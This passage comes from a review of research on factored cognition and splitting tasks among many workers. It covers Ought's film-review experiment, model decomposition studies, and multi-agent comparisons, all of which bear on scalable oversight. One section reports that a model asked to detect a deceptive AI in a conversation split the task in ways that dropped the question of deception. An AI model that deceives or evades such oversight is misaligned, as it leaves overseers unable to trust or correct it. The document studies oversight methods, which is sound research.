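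Ought's most informative published experiment with people, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), tested only evaluation. It used film reviews from Roger Ebert's collection. An expert on Ought's staff read a whole review, which could run to 5,000 characters, and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The same expert then built the best case for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it.

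The judges hadn't read the review. Each saw a single step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true, given the subclaims or quotations below it. The experiment limited judges' text instead of their time, showing them at most 400 characters of support and 200 of rebuttal. At least four people judged each step, and the experiment collected 2,722 judgements in total. The method accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed.

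| Depth of the tree | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the claim alone) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 (quotations) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 (subclaims and quotations) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about 51% of the time. At depth 2, the method did somewhat better than that and rarely accepted a false claim, but it rejected more than half of the true ones. Ought chose these settings after seeing the data. With a different rule for combining the judges' estimates, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 55%. The results don't show a clear difference between depths 1 and 2, although the hypothesis requires that deeper trees do better.

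Ought concluded that factored evaluation can tell some valid arguments from invalid ones but was brittle in this form, because judges disagreed widely about the same step. It proposed larger trees, better instructions and rebuttals in the critic's own words. It also cautioned against generalising, because its own staff had written the claims and picked ones that suited a tree of depth 2, and because some participants had judged several steps of the same tree.

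The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats" as a comment on their maturity. The rest of the review made it clear that they were older, and one was a college graduate, but these details were too scattered for a 200-character rebuttal to include enough of them. In another review, a long paragraph gave a favourable impression of a film although no single sentence in it was favourable. Larger trees might handle both cases. In the first, they could include a separate question about each character's age, though someone would have to notice that age was worth asking about.

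### Early experiments with language models

OpenAI's 2021 book summaries were an early test with a trained model. The model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised those summaries, and so on until only one summary was left. People could judge a summary of a few pages without reading the book. The researchers fixed this way of splitting the task in advance, and it suits summaries because most of a chapter's plot makes sense without the other chapters. Xu and colleagues count this work as an early success in applying factored cognition to a realistic task.

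EleutherAI, a research group, tested GPT-3 on arithmetic with nested brackets. The model saw ten worked examples and then had to solve a new problem, either directly or by writing out the steps. On the simplest problems, writing out the steps raised accuracy from 15.4% to 66.35%. It raised accuracy from 4.4% to 39.45% with one more level of brackets, and from 1.6% to 17.2% with two more. Filling the same space with blanks didn't help, so the gain didn't come just from giving the model more text to process.

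All of those steps were in one continuous text, not divided among a tree of separate workers. A second experiment was closer to such a tree. The model had to evaluate functions defined in terms of other functions, and separate calls to the model listed the values needed, computed them and combined them. It got 22% right at the first level, compared with 2.8% when it answered directly, but only 0.9% at the third. In both experiments, people gave the model examples of how to split the problem. On mathematical word problems, where the steps were less obvious, accuracy stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of the 20% expected from guessing.

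EleutherAI pointed out that errors accumulate when every step has to be right. Christiano said in 2023 that his main regret about research on decomposition was working on it too early, with GPT-3. Later models performed the individual steps much more reliably.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme form of splitting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. When leading models of mid-2025 wrote out all the moves themselves, they usually failed beyond five or six disks.

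Each call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, gave it the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting positions. The software discarded any reply in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (short pieces of text), because these were signs of confusion. It repeated the call until it had received one reply three more times than any other. The system solved the whole puzzle without a mistake.

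The voting explains how. Suppose a single call is right with probability p, its errors are independent, and there is only one competing wrong answer. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance that all s steps go right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

If one call in 1,000 is wrong and the task has about a million steps, the chance of success is practically zero when a single vote decides each step. It rises to about 35% if the winning answer must lead by two votes, and to 99.9% if it must lead by three. Real errors weren't fully independent. Most steps were settled quickly, but one took 18 rounds of voting.

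Small steps also made the voting affordable. If each call had to make 10,000 moves, two calls would rarely produce the same correct list, and under the same assumptions the expected cost would rise by a factor of about 22,000. This is a good argument for short tasks when people already know the steps and each step has one right answer. The argument doesn't carry over directly to questions with several good answers, which Christiano had identified as a difficulty for voting.

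Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution from insight and say they tested only execution. People supplied the strategy and decided that one move was one step. The strategy was the one models most often suggested when asked, so a model could probably have supplied it, but the puzzle is famous and a short program can solve it. They also describe a preliminary system in which models propose ways to split a problem and vote on them. It did well on multiplying large numbers, another task with a known method. They don't know whether some important problems have no suitable decomposition, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

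### Letting the model choose the split

In *Recursive Language Models*, the model chooses how to split the task by writing a program that calls helpers on parts of a text. In most tests, GPT-5 wrote the program and the smaller GPT-5-mini was the helper. The baseline was usually GPT-5 reading the text directly.

On a task that requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. Keeping the text outside the model raised the score to 43.9 without any helpers. Adding one level of helpers raised it to 58.0, two levels to 65.5 and three to 76.0. As the hypothesis predicts, deeper trees did better on a task too big for one worker. Helpers mattered much less on questions about a collection of 1,000 documents. The model scored 88.0 without them and 92.0 with three levels, while a coding agent that kept the documents in files and used no recursion scored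 94.0. Most of the gain on these questions came from keeping the text outside the model, much as Ought's pointers do, rather than from dividing up the thinking.

Adding levels can also worsen performance. With another model, Qwen3-Coder, scores on a related task fell from 48.0 with one level to 32.0 with three, because the helpers wrote faulty programs. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) describes similar problems with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, which made redundant calls, produced badly formatted output and used very large numbers of tokens.

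The most direct evidence on whether workers can find good subquestions comes from a set of long reasoning problems made of connected parts. The researchers compared GPT-5.2 alone, GPT-5.2 choosing its own split, and GPT-5.2 with their hints on how to split the problem:

| Subject | Alone | Its own split | With hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
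| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Overall | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did much worse when it had to choose how to split the task, but once people showed it how, it did better than it did alone. So a useful split existed and the model usually failed to find it, which is the kind of failure Harth predicted for HCH. Much of the large gains in chess and logic may come from the model being able to run programs, which it couldn't do when working alone.

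There is some evidence that splitting is not hard to learn, which would weaken Harth's argument. Training a small model on 1,000 examples of a larger model's splits, taken from unrelated tasks, improved the small model's scores by a median of 28.3%. Showing GPT-5 examples of splits also improved its first attempt, even when the examples came from a different task. But the problems tested have a fairly regular structure, and people already know how to divide them.

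### People answering only the uncertain parts

Xu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini and people together to answer 191 questions about which the model had been least confident. The model split each question into an average of nearly nine subtasks, answered them and gave its confidence in each answer. Non-experts recruited online answered the subtasks on which its confidence was below 0.8. Unlike the isolated workers of HCH, they could see the whole decomposition. The model then combined the answers.

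Accuracy improved by 10 percentage points on questions that required looking up facts, 25 points on questions about long texts and 18 points on very hard academic questions. It fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. Each figure rests on a small number of questions, and the gain on long texts can't have come mainly from people's answers, because the system sent people only 0.5% of the subtasks for those questions. Over the full test, including the questions the model answered alone, the best combination was right 69.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone.

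Splitting the task brought no improvement on the three sets of questions about deception. When asked whether an AI system in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, GPT-5-mini split up the subject of the conversation. For a conversation about gardening, it produced subtasks about gardening advice and none about whether the system was being deceptive, so every subtask could be answered correctly without helping to answer the original question. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* lists as an open problem how to split a task while preserving the purpose of the oversight. For the claim about evaluation, this failure matters more than the gains elsewhere, because detecting deception is one of the main things people want evaluation to do. The researchers tried only one way of splitting tasks, and a better instruction might fix the problem.

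### Teams against a single agent

Many experiments give a team of models more computation than the single model it competes with. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that advantage in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by giving both sides the same overall limit on steps. They compared four kinds of team with a single agent, using nine models and six sets of tasks. Some teams had a coordinator that divided up the work, while in others the members worked independently or discussed the task among themselves.

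On financial analysis, the single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a team with a coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time, a relative gain of 80.8%. Different agents could look into regulation, news and company filings at the same time. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, the single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and the teams between 17.0% and 34.6%. Making an item might take three actions, each depending on the one before. A team would assign one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although a single agent could look up the recipe in one step and could already see the inventory. On software engineering, teams did 2% to 15% worse than the single agent in relative terms, but each configuration was tested on only 20 problems.

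Kim and colleagues correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases. This supports the claim about some tasks, because it shows that people can partly tell in advance where splitting will help. They also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this pattern holds, splitting will become less useful on any given task as models improve, and the tasks where it helps will be harder ones.

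Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and a multi-agent system the same budget of thinking tokens to answer questions that required connecting several facts. In the main comparison, the multi-agent system used one model to plan a sequence of steps, a series of workers that each received an equal share of the budget and passed messages on, and a final call to combine the results. With 1,000 tokens in total, the single agent averaged 41.8% accuracy and the multi-agent system 37.9%. With 10,000 tokens, the figures were 42.6% and 38.7%.

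Other teams caught up as the budget grew. At 10,000 tokens, teams that gave each worker the whole question reached 42.0% to 42.3%, whether their members debated, took different roles or answered independently. The two arrangements that divided the question into subtasks reached only 38.7% and 39.9%. So the lasting disadvantage came from splitting the question, not from using several workers.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that pass between workers. The messages depend on Y only through C, so a standard theorem implies that

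I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Someone who makes perfect use of C can't do worse than someone who sees only M. But real reasoners don't make perfect use of what they see. The product of two long numbers contains no information that isn't in the numbers, yet it is still useful to have someone multiply them. The theorem explains why messages can lose something, but not whether a limited worker is better off with a short message or a long text.

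The experiments support both sides of this. The series of workers did better than the single agent when the researchers replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones, but the single agent still did better when the researchers added irrelevant sentences. In the cases that only the workers got right, they had often explored more possibilities. In the cases that only the single agent got right, the workers had often drifted from the question, and sometimes they had found the answer but left it out of the final reply.

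### How far these workers are from HCH

The experiments differ in ways that affect how much they can tell us about the original claim:

| Test | Worker | Limit on each worker | Who chose the split | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay programming | Volunteer programmer | Ten minutes, all notes visible | The players | The correct answer |
| Film reviews | Person who hadn't read the review | About 600 characters | Ought's staff | An expert who had read it |
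| GPT-3 arithmetic | GPT-3 | A short text | People, through examples | GPT-3 answering directly |
| Towers of Hanoi | GPT-4.1-mini | One move, 750 tokens of output | People | A perfect solution |
| Long texts | GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | The model's context length | The model, sometimes with hints | The same main model alone |
| Uncertain subtasks | Online participants and GPT-5-mini | Uncertain subtasks, whole split visible | GPT-5-mini | People or the model alone |
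| Teams with equal limits | Various models | A share of the total steps or tokens | Mostly the models | One agent with the same total |

Context length is one large difference. GPT-5's limit of 272,000 tokens is about 200,000 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need 14 hours to read that much, and could read only 3,600 words in fifteen minutes. A single call to such a model can therefore do work that HCH would have to divide among dozens of people. The calls in the Towers of Hanoi experiment were much closer to the original idea, but their task was much simpler.

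What models already know also complicates these tests. Christiano's hardest examples involve workers who must produce results in a subject that none of them has had time to learn, but a modern model has already learned calculus and general relativity in training. If a tree of such models solves a physics problem, the success may come from what each worker knew at the start. That success would be good evidence that trees of models can be useful, but weak evidence that short tasks can replace years of study. The tests with film reviews were better in this respect because the judges didn't know what the experts knew. The results were only modestly above chance.

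The failures are also limited evidence. A model that splits a mathematics problem badly may just be bad at splitting, and the researchers' hints showed that a better split existed. Losing at an equal budget doesn't refute the original claim, which allows the tree any finite budget. It does count against the stronger claim that a tree can match any other method with the same resources, and it matters to developers who have to pay for the computation. For the claim about inspection, the loss of about four percentage points in Tran and Kiela's main comparison is a rough estimate of how much performance drops when a model must pass its work on in explicit messages. Their experiment didn't measure whether people would catch enough mistakes to justify that loss.

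A closer test of the original claim would limit each call to a few thousand words, use a subject absent from the model's training data, and require the model to choose the subquestions itself. It would then compare the results with those of the same model reasoning without interruption and with no length limit. None of these experiments met all of these conditions.
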